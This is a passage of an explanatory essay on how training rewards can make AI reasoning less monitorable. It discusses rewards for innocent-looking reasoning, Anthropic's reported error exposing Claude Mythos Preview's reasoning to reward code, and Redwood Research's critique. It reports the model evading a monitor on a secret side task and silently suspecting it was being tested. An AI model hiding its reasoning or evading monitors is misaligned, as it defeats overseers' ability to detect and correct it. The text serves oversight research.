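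The rewards also encourage different omissions. A length reward makes a model drop whatever it can spare, which may or may not be what a monitor needs. Rewarding innocent-looking reasoning favours leaving out exactly what the monitor is looking for. OpenAI's ordinary training runs used no direct reward for the content or style of the reasoning. They probably also covered a much wider range of tasks than the single-loophole experiments, so any one flawed reward would have had less influence.

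Some of the disagreement comes from the measures. Anwar and colleagues had another model rate how complete the reasoning looked. On the mathematics task, adding the reward for looking innocent raised this rating from 2.1 to 3.3 out of 4, while the monitor became less accurate. Readability stayed close to the maximum throughout. Reasoning can therefore be clear and seem thorough but still be misleading, so a high rating of this kind is no reassurance about a model trained against a monitor.

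### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model as its best-aligned to date by essentially all available measures, and leaves detailed discussion of the remaining risks to a separate update. In that update, Anthropic says it does not train against monitors that read chains of thought or internal activity, with two exceptions. Filters that could see the reasoning helped select some example transcripts from earlier models, and the technical error already mentioned affected about 8% of episodes.

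The error affected episodes in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, did office tasks, or worked on a small set of science and engineering problems. In some of these episodes, the reward code included preference models, which learn from human rankings. Anthropic accepts that the error would have put some pressure on the reasoning. It doesn't know whether the effect was significant, but thinks it plausible that the model became somewhat better at reasoning opaquely or keeping secrets.

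In one Anthropic test, the model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. In another Anthropic test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and its performance didn't suffer. This suggests that, at least in mathematics, the model wasn't using its wording as a private code.

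Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, the model's internal activity indicated that it suspected it was being tested, although it wrote nothing about this in its reasoning.

Redwood Research criticises Anthropic mainly for letting the error happen again. Before the two technical errors, the company had also exposed the reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because it hadn't decided whether to avoid this. Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and built a fairly reliable check in a couple of weeks. It worries that such mistakes will become more likely as AI systems take over more of development, and that later models trained on Mythos Preview's reasoning could inherit its omissions. It also praises Anthropic for reporting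 the error, and notes that the company's safety claims don't depend much on reading the model's reasoning.

Redwood's criticism of the process is convincing regardless of how the error affected the model. If a developer intends to keep reasoning out of the reward and repeatedly fails, outsiders have less reason to trust that the rest of the training went as planned.

The effect on the model is much less certain. The reward code could see the reasoning in 8% of episodes, but the reasoning may have changed the reward in fewer. Some code may have ignored it, and a preference model may have rewarded a pleasant tone without penalising any particular thought. The higher success rate on secret tasks could reflect a more capable model. Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 can't isolate the cause, because the same error affected all three. The unwritten suspicions about tests could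 also have other causes, such as the indirect pressure of rewarding answers.

Redwood's proposed check, which varies only the reasoning, would show how much of the 8% mattered to the scores. To learn how the error affected the model, researchers would have to train a second copy without it and compare the two.
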